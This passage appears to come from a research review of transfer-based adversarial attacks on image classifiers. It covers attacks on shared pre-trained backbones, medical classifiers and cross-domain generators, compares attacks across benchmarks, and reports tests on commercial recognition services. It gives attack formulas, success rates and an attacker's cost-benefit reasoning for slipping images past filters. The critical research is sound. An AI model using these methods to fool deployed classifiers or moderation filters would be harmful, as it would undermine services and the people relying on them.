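### Earlier attacks on reused networks

Researchers knew of this weakness well before the recent experiments. In *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models*, Rezaei and Liu (2019) describe a 2018 attack by Wang, Yao and colleagues that requires the public model and one picture from the target class. The attack alters a source picture until its features at a chosen layer resemble those of the target picture. Any later layers then receive similar inputs, whatever their weights.

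Rezaei and Liu's attack doesn't need that picture. It creates an image that strongly activates one neuron at the end of the backbone and keeps the others near zero. If the neuron's activation is a, and its weights for two labels are 0.3 and 0.2, the labels' scores differ by 0.1a. With a = 10, the first label gets a probability of 73%, and with a = 1,000 it gets almost 100%. The attacker doesn't know which label will score highest, but can try one neuron after another.

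The attack was tested on VGG-Face, a public face-recognition network, with a frozen backbone and a new head for recognizing a few people. With five people, 87.8% of the crafted images triggered one of the identities with over 99% confidence, compared with 12.6% of random photographs of other faces. With twenty people, the attack's rate was 79.2%.

The attack can start from a blank picture and has no perturbation budget, so these images are not small perturbations of real photographs. It aims for an activation of 1,000, while the largest that Rezaei and Liu observed for ordinary faces was about 47. When they limited the crafted images' activations to 50, the attack almost stopped working. The high rates show how easily unnatural features can fool a linear head, but they don't measure how often a barely visible change would.

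Rezaei and Liu also found that retraining more of the backbone made the attack less effective, though they still considered it effective. Training three new layers instead of one reduced the success rate at 95% confidence only slightly, from 91.7% to 89.5%.

### Surrogates built on 21 public backbones

Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, tested the same weakness with ordinary bounded perturbations. They trained 352 classifiers from 21 backbones, including AlexNets, ResNets and two small vision transformers. All the backbones came from self-supervised training, in which a network learns from unlabelled pictures, for instance by predicting the colours of a grey image. The classifiers differed in three ways:

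- The training data were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Oxford-IIIT Pets (cat and dog breeds) or Oxford Flowers-102.
- The tuning mode was either head-only tuning or full fine-tuning.
- The head had one layer or three.

Arakelyan and colleagues tested each classifier on attack images made on the others with the same backbone, and they report about 20,000 surrogate–target comparisons. The 16 combinations of data, mode and depth give 240 ordered pairs per backbone, or about 5,000 across all backbones, so they apparently counted each pair under several attacks.

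They also proposed a "backbone attack" that needs no surrogate head or labels. It uses PGD to push the picture's features away from their original direction:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B_\varepsilon(x)}\Big(x^t + \alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\nabla_{x^t}\big[1-\cos\big(B(x^t),B(x)\big)\big]\Big)$$

In the example above, moving the features from (3, 1) to (1, 2) lowers their cosine similarity to the original features from 1 to 0.71. Cosine similarity ignores length, so halving every feature wouldn't help the attack. This suits a linear head without constant terms, because halving every feature wouldn't change how it ranks the labels.

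The attack needs a random start because the similarity is at its maximum of 1 at the original picture, where its gradient is zero and PGD would not move. Arakelyan and colleagues describe a random start in the text but make it optional in their pseudocode, which could matter for replication.

Attacks made on surrogates lost the most success when the attacker didn't know the target's tuning mode, less when the attacker didn't know its dataset, and least when the attacker didn't know the depth of its head. Against targets with head-only tuning, transferred attacks succeeded almost as often as attacks with full access. Transfer was much weaker against fully fine-tuned targets, and knowing the dataset or head depth hardly helped there. This pattern would be expected if most of the transfer comes from the frozen features.

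Surrogate attacks also weakened on Pets and Flowers. Arakelyan and colleagues note that these datasets are more specialised, although they are less varied than CIFAR-100. Some surrogates had trained on different labels from the target's, such as a CIFAR-10 surrogate for a Pets target. The paper doesn't specify which label the surrogate's loss used then, so it is hard to separate the effect of the images from that of the labels.

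The backbone attack did better than almost all the surrogate attacks, and Arakelyan and colleagues report that it was highly effective regardless of tuning mode, dataset or depth. An attack that uses a surrogate's loss mainly disturbs the features that the surrogate's head uses, while the backbone attack is designed to disturb the features as a whole. The weights of the fully fine-tuned surrogates and targets had also moved away from the original ones.

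Arakelyan and colleagues also conclude that having the backbone's weights is as useful as knowing everything else about the target's training. They tested this by training two sets of classifiers that differed only in batch size, the number of pictures processed together during training. Images made on one set transferred to the other about as well as images from the backbone attack, or slightly worse. But both sets started from the same ResNet-50 backbone, so the attacker who supposedly lacked the weights had a surrogate containing either the target's exact frozen backbone or another fine-tuned version of the same backbone. A fairer test would use surrogates trained from an unrelated backbone.

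### What the transfer rates count

The main experiments have the same gap because every surrogate shares its target's backbone. They can show which differences reduce transfer between models with the same backbone, but not how much sharing a backbone increases transfer.

The comparison with black-box attacks doesn't fill this gap. Arakelyan and colleagues used the Square attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help, and allowed it ten queries per image. They describe this query budget as sizeable, but also note that black-box attacks typically need between 1,000 and 100,000 queries. Beating a ten-query attack is relevant to a service that blocks users quickly, but it doesn't establish an advantage over an attacker who can make many more queries.

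Their transfer rate also counts every test picture that the target mislabels after the attack, including those it already mislabelled. The table shows how much this could matter. The second column gives the error rate of random guessing when all classes are equally common, and the two right-hand columns are averages calculated from their results for each backbone.

| Dataset | Random guessing | Five backbones pre-trained to predict colours | Other 16 backbones |
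|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 89.0% | 54.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.0% | 98.5% | 74.2% |
| Pets | 97.3% | 50.0% | 46.5% |
| Flowers | 99.0% | 25.4% | 30.0% |

On both CIFAR datasets, the rates for the colour-predicting backbones almost equal those of random guessing. The attacks may have reduced these classifiers to guessing, or the classifiers may have been little better than guessing beforehand. Arakelyan and colleagues say that their training recipe reproduced state-of-the-art accuracy, but they don't list each classifier's accuracy before the attack. On Flowers, three of these five backbones, one ResNet and two AlexNets, have a rate of exactly 24.91%, which would be surprising if the attack alone determined the rate.

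The differences between datasets are therefore uncertain too. CIFAR-100 may have a higher rate than CIFAR-10 partly because its classifiers make more mistakes even when they are not attacked.

Network size seems to have had little effect in the one pair of backbones that allows a fairly direct comparison. ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 were both trained with SimCLR, a self-supervised method that teaches a network to recognise altered copies of the same picture, and their average rates differ by less than five points on each dataset. But the surrogate and target changed size together, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

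None of the 21 backbones is a large model trained on both pictures and text, such as OpenAI's CLIP, so the rates can't be assumed to hold for such models. The theory suggests a test on CLIP, which can classify a picture by comparing its features with those of short text descriptions, one for each label. The descriptions then act as the head, and a change to the picture's features could affect many sets of labels. The test would have to measure whether a small pixel budget can shift the features far enough.

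### ImageNet weights in medical classifiers

Medical imaging provides a better control because researchers have compared models that share pre-training with models that don't. In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) trained Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121 networks on eye photographs, chest X-rays and microscope images of lymph nodes, starting some networks from ImageNet weights and others from random weights. They describe the ImageNet weights as an initialisation, so training presumably updated the whole network.

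They attacked these networks with FGSM and PGD, using a small L-infinity budget of about 2.6 out of 255 brightness steps. They measured performance by AUC, which for a two-class task is the chance that the network scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one. An AUC of 1 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is guessing and 0 is a completely reversed ranking, so a lower AUC after the attack means better transfer.

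| Target and surrogate | Eye photographs | Chest X-rays | Lymph nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, pre-trained target | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| No attack, randomly initialised target | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same architecture, both pre-trained | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Same architecture, both random | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same architecture, pre-trained target, random surrogate | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
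| Different architectures, both pre-trained | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Different architectures, both random | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

For eye photographs, attack images made on a randomly initialised surrogate reduced the pre-trained targets' AUC only to 0.80, while those made on another pre-trained network completely reversed the targets' ranking. The pre-trained targets were therefore not simply easier to fool, and a shared starting point can still help an attacker after full fine-tuning, even though Arakelyan and colleagues found that such tuning sharply reduces transfer.

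ImageNet pre-training also increased transfer between Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121 on eye photographs and X-rays. These networks have different layers and can't start from the same weights, so shared weights can't fully explain why pre-training increases transfer. The two networks probably learned similar features from ImageNet. On eye photographs, adversarial images transferred better between different architectures with pre-training than between identical architectures without it.

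Lymph-node images gave the opposite result, with attacks transferring less between pre-trained networks. Bortsova and colleagues note that pre-training seemed to increase transfer more when it improved classification more. It raised the AUC by 0.08 on eye photographs, by 0.03 on X-rays and not at all on lymph nodes. This makes sense if a network keeps more of its ImageNet features when they are useful for the new task, but three datasets are too few to establish the relation.

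The amount of training data may also matter. When Bortsova and colleagues trained the targets on about a tenth of the data and the surrogates on other patients' images, pre-training increased transfer on lymph nodes too. This may be because a network trained on less new data stays closer to its starting weights. However, the surrogates had far more data than the targets, so the size of the target's training set was not the only thing that changed.

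Even without pre-training, attacks between networks of the same architecture were substantially weaker when the surrogate and target had trained on different patients' images, even though the images were two halves of the same collection. Studies that train both models on identical images may therefore overestimate the danger to a hospital system that uses private data.

Bortsova and colleagues also ran a control that the explanation-guided studies often lack. They shuffled each adversarial perturbation among the pixels and tested it again. At the same budget, the shuffled perturbations lowered the AUC by at most 0.01, so the arrangement of the original perturbations caused nearly all of the drop.

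### Perturbations learned on other kinds of picture

An attacker may not have pictures from the target's domain. In *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019) trained a generator to fool a fixed surrogate. The generator is a network that takes a picture and outputs an altered version within the budget. Once trained, it can alter a new picture in a single pass, without computing gradients for it.

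Their hardest test used ChexNet, a DenseNet-121 trained to diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays, as the surrogate. The generator was trained on X-rays, paintings or comics and then altered ImageNet photographs. The table gives the share of predictions that changed for three ImageNet networks, with an L-infinity budget of 10/255.

| Source of the changes | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
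| Gaussian noise | 23.6% | 18.1% | 17.1% |
| Generator trained on X-rays | 40.8% | 22.0% | 20.5% |
| Generator trained on paintings | 47.1% | 31.5% | 29.0% |
| Generator trained on comics | 48.5% | 33.7% | 31.8% |

The attack partly transfers between domains, but the X-ray generator did only about four points better than noise on ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. The paintings and comics generators did better, perhaps because those images have more texture and colour. If ChexNet started from ImageNet weights, as is common in medical imaging, the models in this test would not be completely unrelated either.

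The success rates of up to about 99% in the paper's abstract come from an easier test, in which the generator was trained on paintings or comics but the surrogate was an ImageNet network. Images from a generator trained on paintings against VGG-16 fooled VGG-19 99.0% of the time and ResNet-152 47.9%. What the surrogate has learned seems to matter more than the generator's training images. When the generator was trained on paintings and the target was VGG-19, replacing ChexNet with ResNet-152 as the surrogate raised the success rate from 47.1% to 85.9%, although this also changed the architecture.

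The paper's conclusion also cites a rate of about 88% for X-rays, which comes from VGG-19 with a budget of 32/255. At that budget, Gaussian noise alone changed 61.1% of the predictions.

In *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained generators on ImageNet and tested them on seven other datasets. Four have broad categories. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10 contain small photographs of objects, and SVHN contains house-number digits. The other three divide birds, cars or aircraft into fine-grained categories. The attacker had no pictures from the target datasets during training and could not query the target model.

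Zhang and colleagues train a generator to lower the cosine similarity between the surrogate's middle-layer features for the original and altered images. Their method resembles the later backbone attack, except that it trains a generator and uses an earlier layer. They argue that a loss based on the final labels can overfit the source dataset, whereas middle layers compute more general features.

The table gives the targets' accuracy after each attack, averaged over four surrogates and calculated from their results. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The perturbation budget was 10/255.

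| Attack | What it changes | Broad categories | Fine distinctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 85.4% | 90.9% |
| PGD | Label scores | 75.7% | 83.1% |
| Dispersion reduction | Middle-layer features | 70.9% | 84.0% |
| Self-supervised perturbation | Features | 69.3% | 62.3% |
| Generator of Naseer and colleagues | Label scores | 67.8% | 63.2% |
| Generator of Zhang and colleagues | Middle-layer features | 62.8% | 46.5% |

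The closest comparison is between the two generators, where the one that attacks features did better by 5 points on broad categories and 17 on fine distinctions. But a feature loss is not always enough, since dispersion reduction, which tries to make the feature maps uniform, did slightly worse than PGD on fine distinctions.

The drop in accuracy varied widely between datasets. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, Zhang and colleagues' generator reduced accuracy from 74.3% to 22.5% on CIFAR-100, but only from 96.0% to 90.4% on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Zhang and colleagues found that ImageNet's brightness values vary about twice as much as SVHN's, so they randomly changed the average brightness and contrast during training. This lowered the average accuracy on broad categories by another 2.7 points.

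The attack's large effect on the bird, car and aircraft datasets may partly come from related backbones. The target models for these datasets used standard architectures such as ResNet-50, which developers usually initialize with ImageNet weights. If these models were initialized that way, the attack transferred to new labels and images but not to an unrelated feature extractor. Repeating the attack on the same architectures trained from random weights would separate the effect of pre-training from that of the images.

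### Attribution when the labels change

Explanation-guided attacks face a further problem when surrogate and target have different labels. The gradient of a label's score on a backbone with a linear head is

$$\nabla_x s_y = J(x)^{\mathsf T}\, v_y$$

where J(x) contains the derivatives of the backbone's features with respect to the pixels. On a shared frozen backbone, J(x) is the same for every head, but v_y belongs to one label of one head. Suppose the first feature has derivatives (2, 1, 0) with respect to three pixels and the second has (0, 1, 2). A label that uses only the first feature is most sensitive to pixel 1. A label on another head that uses only the second feature doesn't respond to pixel 1 at all. A one-pixel mask computed for the first label would therefore be useless against the second, even though the backbones are identical.

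An attacker must also choose which label to explain. An ImageNet classifier has no correct label for a house-number digit, so the attacker would have to explain the closest wrong one. A SHAP map could accurately show the evidence for that label and still miss the strokes that separate a 3 from an 8.

An attacker could avoid labels by explaining the features instead. SHAP needs a single number to divide among the pixels, so the attacker could use the similarity between the features of a partly blanked picture and those of the full one:

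$$v(S) = \cos\big(B(x_S),\, B(x)\big)$$

Here x_S is the picture with only the pixels in S visible. A pixel would score highly if restoring it usually brought the features closer to their original direction. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM would produce blank maps for this quantity because its gradient is zero at the original picture. SHAP and integrated gradients could avoid this because they also use pictures further from the original. However, the map might favour pixels that affect features the target's head ignores.

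Arakelyan and colleagues did not use attributions, so their results can't show whether such a map would help. The feature-importance and neuron-attribution attacks described earlier target a middle layer, but they use a class score to determine which features matter, so they still depend on the surrogate's labels.

A closer test comes from a variant of the generator by Zhang and colleagues, which uses a label-free attention map. For each position in a middle layer, it averages the C feature maps and takes the absolute value:

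$$A = \frac{1}{C}\left|\sum_{i=1}^{C} f_i(x)\right|$$

This resembles Grad-CAM, except that every feature map has the same weight instead of one that depends on a class. If four maps have values of 4, 0, 2 and 2 at one position and 0, 0, 0 and 2 at another, the positions receive their averages, 2 and 0.5, as weights. The generator learns to disturb the features at the first position more. The resulting map of weights measures how active the features are, not how much each pixel contributed to an output.

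Adding the map reduced average accuracy on the fine-grained datasets from 46.5% to 36.4%. It made almost no difference on broad categories, where accuracy went from 62.8% to 63.0%. A label-free map can help an attack transfer to new labels, but the benefit depends on the dataset.

Zhang and colleagues used the map only while training the generator on ImageNet. At test time, the generator altered bird and car pictures without maps of them. The improvement is therefore not evidence that a map of the target picture can guide the attack. An experiment could test this by adding a SHAP mask based on feature similarity to the backbone attack and comparing it with a random mask of the same size, on both frozen and fully fine-tuned targets.

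## Benchmarks and tests on commercial image-recognition services

Most of the transfer rates for attribution-based attacks come from the researchers who invented each attack, and who also chose its surrogate models, its target models and the attacks it was compared with. Benchmarks remove much of that freedom by running many attacks under the same rules. Tests on commercial services remove more of it, because researchers can't choose or inspect the target model.

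### Three benchmarks for transferred images

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, ran more than 30 attacks. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, ran 23 and grouped them by technique to compare similar attacks under the same settings. The newest of the three benchmarks, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, covers more than a hundred attacks. All three include attacks that use attributions.

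| | Li and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet pictures | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| L-infinity budget | 8/255 | 16/255 | 16/255 |
| Steps per attack | 100 | Enough to converge | 10 |
| Surrogates in the main comparison | Ten, used one at a time | ResNet-50 | Mostly ResNet-50 |

### Where attribution-based attacks rank

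Zhao and colleagues report the results most favourable to attributions. The table gives transfer rates from ResNet-50. DI is a 2019 attack that randomly resizes and pads the picture before computing each gradient. FIA is the feature-importance attack, and NAA is the neuron-attribution attack.

| Attack | DenseNet-121 | VGG19 | Inception-v3 | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 79.6% | 72.7% | 43.6% | 21.2% |
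| Momentum | 85.7% | 78.1% | 55.8% | 31.4% |
| DI | 99.0% | 99.1% | 69.8% | 36.9% |
| FIA | 97.5% | 97.1% | 88.4% | 61.8% |
| NAA | 96.7% | 95.3% | 85.0% | 55.0% |

On Inception-v3 and ViT-B, FIA and NAA beat every momentum and input-transformation attack in the benchmark by at least 15 points. On DenseNet-121 and VGG19, DI did slightly better than FIA and NAA, so testing only these two easier targets could have suggested that attributions were unnecessary.

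The advantage shrinks when the comparison attack combines several techniques. Li and colleagues first added FIA and NAA to a basic iterative attack. They then searched for the strongest combination of existing techniques that use no attributions, and added FIA and NAA to it. That combination adds random noise to the image, drops patches of the perturbation, resizes and shifts the image, and uses a form of momentum. The table gives the targets' accuracy after the attack, averaged over all surrogates, so lower figures mean stronger attacks.

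| Attribution method added | Basic iterative attack | Best combination |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 42.4% |
| FIA | 80.1% | 54.1% |
| NAA | 72.7% | 42.6% |

On average, NAA lowered accuracy by 19 points when added to the basic attack but had almost no effect when added to the strong one, and FIA made the strong attack weaker. NAA still helped the strong attack by 4 points on Inception-v3, the surrogate in the original comparison, and by 5 on MLP-Mixer, a network with neither convolutions nor attention layers. But it had helped the basic attack by 17 points on Inception-v3, so the strong attack's random changes to the picture already provided most of NAA's benefit.

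Li and colleagues also ran a control that Huang and Kong's paper lacked. TAIG, the attack that follows integrated gradients, averages many gradients at each step. The control averaged the same number of gradients from dimmed and noisy copies of the picture, without computing an attribution, and it transferred better than TAIG. The attack that penalises interactions between perturbed pixels also did worse than a control that dropped patches of the perturbation and averaged the same number of gradients. That attack's success is therefore weaker support for the interaction theory than it first appeared.

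The 2026 benchmark includes a similar comparison between MIG, which combines momentum with integrated gradients, and SIM, an older attack that combines momentum with gradients averaged over dimmed copies of the image. If the sign of an integrated gradient mostly reflects the average gradient of dimmed copies, the two attacks should perform about equally. The table gives average transfer rates from ResNet-50 to the seven other ordinary networks, calculated from the individual results in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*.

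| Attack | Uses attributions? | Average transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum | No | 34.3% |
| FIA | Yes | 39.4% |
| NAA | Yes | 40.4% |
| MIG | Yes | 48.4% |
| SIM | No | 48.5% |
| DI | No | 50.9% |
| MuMoDIG | Yes | 73.0% |
| BFA | Yes | 80.7% |
| SIA | No | 81.0% |
| MEF | No | 86.7% |
| OPS | No | 96.5% |

MIG and SIM differ by less than 1.5 points on each of the seven targets, so the attribution seems to add little to MIG beyond the dimmed copies.

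Attributions do better in BFA, which builds on FIA but treats features that support the correct label differently from those that count against it. BFA roughly doubles FIA's transfer rate but only matches SIA, which transforms blocks of the image. The two strongest attacks in the table, MEF and OPS, use no attributions. MEF searches for adversarial images around which the loss is flat, and OPS combines random perturbations with many transformations.

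### Why the rankings disagree

Images made with FIA on ResNet-50 fooled Inception-v3 88.4% of the time in one benchmark and 40.2% of the time in another that used the same budget. FIA beat the momentum attack by 33 percentage points in the first benchmark and by 3 in the second.

The number of steps is one likely cause of the gap between the benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues plotted transfer against step count and found that momentum attacks peak within about ten steps and can get worse after that, while other types of attack had often not finished by then. A limit of ten steps therefore stops momentum attacks near their best and may stop feature attacks too early. The two ResNet-50s may also differ, because *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* recommends newer public weights that resist attacks better. Zhao's curves use a fixed surrogate, so they don't show how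 much of the gap comes from different weights.

The number of altered copies per step also affects the results. VT, an attack that averages gradients over noisy copies, beat DI by 68.6% to 65.4% when VT used 20 copies and DI used one. When Zhao and colleagues gave DI 20 copies as well, it reached 76.5%. They also found that DI transferred 10 to 16 points better than Admix, a later attack that mixes in other pictures, whereas Admix is about 10 points ahead in the 2026 results. The 2026 benchmark fixes the number of steps but not the number of gradients within each step, and the paper warns against comparing attacks across categories. MuMoDIG's lead over FIA therefore comes partly from using more computation, since FIA needs only one gradient per step once its weights have been computed.

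The best surrogate depends on the target. Li and colleagues generally had more success with vision transformers as surrogates than with older convolutional networks. In one comparison, images made on ViT-B reduced their targets' average accuracy to 28.8%, and images made on ResNet-50 reduced it to 32.0%. But the ResNet-50 images were more effective against VGG-19, reducing its accuracy to 2.7% compared with 28.3% for the ViT-B images, while the ViT-B images were more effective against Swin-B, reducing its accuracy to 23.3% compared with 47.7%. ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B share an architecture but performed quite differently as surrogates, so training matters here, as it did in the controlled experiments.

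Zhao and colleagues measured how well Grad-CAM maps captured what each of several modified ResNet-50 surrogates relied on, and report that map quality was negatively correlated with attack transfer. The correlation rests on six networks and depends heavily on one of them, which had the best transfer rate (99.5%), the worst maps and an accuracy of only 34.9%. Another modified network improved on the original in both transfer and map quality. The experiment used ordinary gradients to make the adversarial images, so it doesn't rule out that better maps would help an attack that uses them.

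### Visible quality at the same budget

Two attacks can have the same L-infinity budget and still alter a picture by very different amounts. Suppose both have a budget of 16 brightness steps. One moves every pixel by 16, and the other has a root-mean-square change of 8. Their peak signal-to-noise ratios, a standard measure of image quality, are

$$20\log_{10}\frac{255}{16} \approx 24 \text{ dB} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 20\log_{10}\frac{255}{8} \approx 30 \text{ dB}$$

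A higher ratio means a cleaner picture, so the second attack does less visible damage although both obey the same limit.

Zhao and colleagues compared attacks using this measure and four others, and asked people to judge the pictures. Almost all the transfer attacks produced more noticeable changes than PGD on all five measures, and the differences between attacks were large. Some of the gain in transfer rates at a fixed budget may therefore come from using more of that budget. A classifier could also identify from the pictures which attack had changed them, which might help a defender trace an attack.

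This complicates the comparison by Mollard and colleagues, who matched SHAP and FGSM by eye. Equal L-infinity budgets would not have made the images look equally altered. Reporting transfer and visible quality at several budgets would avoid having to choose between matching the budgets and matching the images' appearance.

### What a common protocol fixes

A shared protocol removes several flaws of the original papers. It gives rival attacks the same pictures and budget, and it can stop researchers from tuning an attack on the targets they report. Li and colleagues chose each attack's settings on 500 separate pictures, and their main conclusions held on 15 further networks that had played no part in the tuning. They also passed each adversarial image through the target's usual resizing and cropping, which many earlier papers had skipped. For one basic attack, this raised the targets' average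 accuracy from 86.2% to 87.8%.

File formats can also matter. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* notes that several studies test images with fractional pixel values, which ordinary image files can't store, and recommends saving the images to files before testing them.

In all three benchmarks, the ordinary surrogates and targets learned the same ImageNet labels, so the rankings don't show how the attacks perform on digits, faces or scans. Zhao and colleagues explicitly leave transfer between datasets out of scope. None of the attacks named in the three benchmarks uses SHAP to pick pixels, so the rankings don't include the SHAP attack of Mollard and colleagues, EG-Booster or XSub.

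The studies also measure success differently. Li and colleagues used only pictures that every target in the main comparison labelled correctly before the attack. The 2026 benchmark calculates its success rate over all adversarial images, and nearly every attack scores between 38% and 51% on its adversarially trained network. Even the weak basic iterative attack scores 39.7% there, so much of that score probably comes from errors the network would make on unaltered images.

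### How to score an attack on a commercial service

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, first posted in 2016, reports an early test of adversarial images on a deployed system. The system belonged to Clarifai, an image-recognition company that had disclosed neither its models nor its training data. Most of the untargeted images fooled the system, whether they were made on VGG-16 alone or on an ensemble of surrogate models. Clarifai returned a label close to the attacker's choice for 18% of the targeted images made on the ensemble and 2% of those made on VGG-16.

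"Close to" was necessary because Clarifai used different labels from the surrogates. Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, scored attacks more systematically. They used pictures from ten ImageNet classes to test Google Cloud Vision, Amazon Rekognition, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu Cloud, which return several labels per picture with a confidence for each. For each class and service, they inspected the responses to unaltered pictures and listed by hand the labels that counted as correct. An attack succeeded if none of those labels remained above 50% confidence for Google and Amazon, or 10% for Alibaba and Baidu.

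For example, Amazon labelled one unaltered picture of a baseball "Sports" with 91.7% confidence and "Baseball" with 78.9%. An attack that removes "Baseball" but leaves "Sports" at 60% succeeds if the list accepts only "Baseball", but fails if it accepts both labels. The rates therefore depend on the hand-made lists and thresholds, and Mao and colleagues advise against using their figures to rank the services.

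They also warn that commercial services may not return meaningful labels for images from small academic datasets. When they sent a handwritten zero to Amazon's service, it returned "Text", "Number" and "Symbol" but not the digit. MNIST results, including EG-Booster's largest gains, may therefore have no direct counterpart on a general recognition service.

### What worked against four services

Mao and colleagues tested two tasks, object recognition and classifying faces as male or female. For each task, they altered 200 pictures in 180 ways, producing 36,000 adversarial images. The 180 settings combined different surrogate models, training methods and nine attacks, none of which used attributions. The attacks included FGSM, PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack.

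The first column of figures below gives the average success rate in object recognition over all the ResNet surrogates and attacks. The second comes from a test that used almost no information from the surrogate. The researchers randomly moved every colour value up or down by 0.1 and redrew this noise until it fooled the surrogate, up to 1,000 times.

| Service | Average of the nine attacks | Random noise |
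|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 39.1% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 36.7% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 16.5% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 25.4% |

The noise did better than the average attack on every service. The comparison is uneven, because some of the nine attacks search for the smallest change that works, while the noise changed every pixel value by about 25 of 255 brightness steps. Still, the result means that a high success rate against a service can come largely from damage to the picture. Bortsova and colleagues found the opposite with medical images, where shuffled perturbations did almost nothing, but they limited changes to about a tenth of that size.

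The correlation between success and L2 size exceeded 0.8, while the correlation with L-infinity size was at most 0.41. This puts sparse attacks at a disadvantage, because at the same L-infinity budget, an attack that changes a quarter of the pixels has half the L2 size of one that changes them all. A mask based on attributions would have to compensate by choosing much better pixels, and this study did not test whether it can.

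The depth of the surrogate had little effect on attack success in object recognition. ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 performed equally well, and a statistical model of the success rates explained 90% of the variation with or without depth. On faces, ResNet-18 was the best surrogate, but only by about two points over ResNet-50. Among VGG surrogates, the 16-layer version did about 8 points better than those with 11, 13 or 19 layers. Mao and colleagues conclude that a medium depth is best. However, they used only one network at each VGG depth, so the peak at 16 layers may reflect that particular network. Earlier studies had also found VGG-16 to be an unusually good surrogate.

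Pre-training had small and inconsistent effects. For objects, it lowered the untargeted success rate by about 2 points but raised by a similar amount the rate at which a service returned the surrogate's wrong label. For faces, it raised the error rates for both sexes by 1 to 2 points. Mao and colleagues suggest that pre-training helps more on simpler tasks. But they trained only the last layer of the pre-trained object networks and updated all the weights of the face networks, so the results could also reflect this difference in fine-tuning. Since the services' training is secret, these results can't show what happens when surrogate and target share a backbone.

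### Attribution-based attacks on Google Cloud Vision

Zhao and colleagues tested attribution-based attacks, along with others, on Google Cloud Vision. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, FIA succeeded on 74% of the pictures and NAA on 73%, compared with 55% for PGD, 61% for the momentum attack and 65% for DI. The Google figures are all whole percentages, while the others have a decimal place, so the sample was probably around 100 pictures. With so few pictures, the 9-point gap between FIA and DI could easily be due to chance, but the 19-point gap between FIA and PGD is stronger evidence of a real difference.

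Three generators trained to produce perturbations had the best results, succeeding on 86% to 94% of the pictures without using attributions. These rates are not comparable with the 23.2% average that Mao and colleagues found on Google, because the attacks and pictures differed and the service may have changed between the two tests.

The ranking of attacks on Google only partly matched their ranking on ordinary networks. FIA beat PGD in both settings. But AA, which disturbs a middle layer without weighting its features by importance, did 18 points worse than PGD on DenseNet-121 and 12 points better on Google. DI came close to 100% on DenseNet-121 but finished slightly behind Admix on Google. Benchmarks that use similar convolutional networks as surrogates and targets therefore seem unreliable for predicting small differences between attacks on a service.

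The one-step attack FGSM transferred better than the iterative attack PGD to the four commercial services. It also did better in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, where its attack success rate averaged 28.5% on the seven unseen networks, against 19.6% for its iterative version. FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the maximum allowed, which makes its perturbations larger in L2 norm and may explain both results.

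The same review describes transfer attacks on models that combine pictures and text. One, VLAttack, alters both inputs and fools vision-language models that weren't used to create the altered inputs. The benchmark tests only image classifiers, so its rankings don't show whether FIA or NAA would work on a multimodal service.

### Which picture will transfer?

Transfer rates are averages over many images, but an attacker may need one particular image to work. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, argue that in a black-box setting it is practically impossible to predict whether a given adversarial image will fool a particular target. They conclude that the threat has been exaggerated, at least from attackers for whom a failed attempt has serious consequences.

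The cost of failure can be put into a simple formula. If an image has a probability p of working, success brings a gain G and failure costs C, an attempt pays on average when

$$pG > (1-p)C \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{C}{G} < \frac{p}{1-p}$$

At FIA's 74% success rate on Google, an attempt is worthwhile on average unless the loss from failure is more than about 2.8 times the gain from success. At the average success rate of 6.4% on Alibaba, the loss must be less than 7% of the gain. A failed attempt matters much more to someone trying to get one banned picture past a filter that suspends accounts than to someone uploading thousands from disposable accounts.

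The argument is weaker when the attacker can test images before the real attack. Anyone with access to a public recognition service can submit a batch of images and keep the ones that work, and Mao and colleagues consider attackers who maintain such a collection. The argument applies fully to a system that the attacker can't query beforehand.

An attacker can get some indication of whether a particular image will fool a service without querying it. Mao and colleagues measured the gap between the probabilities the surrogate gave to its wrong label and to the next most likely label. Success on the services rose almost linearly with this gap. The gap between raw scores, which earlier work had used, predicted success poorly, partly because it depends on the scale of the scores. If two labels have raw scores of 10 and 6, doubling both scores doubles the gap from 4 to 8, but the gap between their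 probabilities rises only from 0.96 to almost 1.

This doesn't refute Katzir and Elovici, because the linear relation holds for groups of images, and a group with better odds still contains images that fail. An attacker could use the gap to choose the most promising of several candidates but still wouldn't know whether that one would work. *OTI* (2026) proposes a model-free measure of how easily an image can be attacked. It could help an attacker choose which image to alter, but it can't predict which models the altered image would fool, because an image's score is the same for every model.
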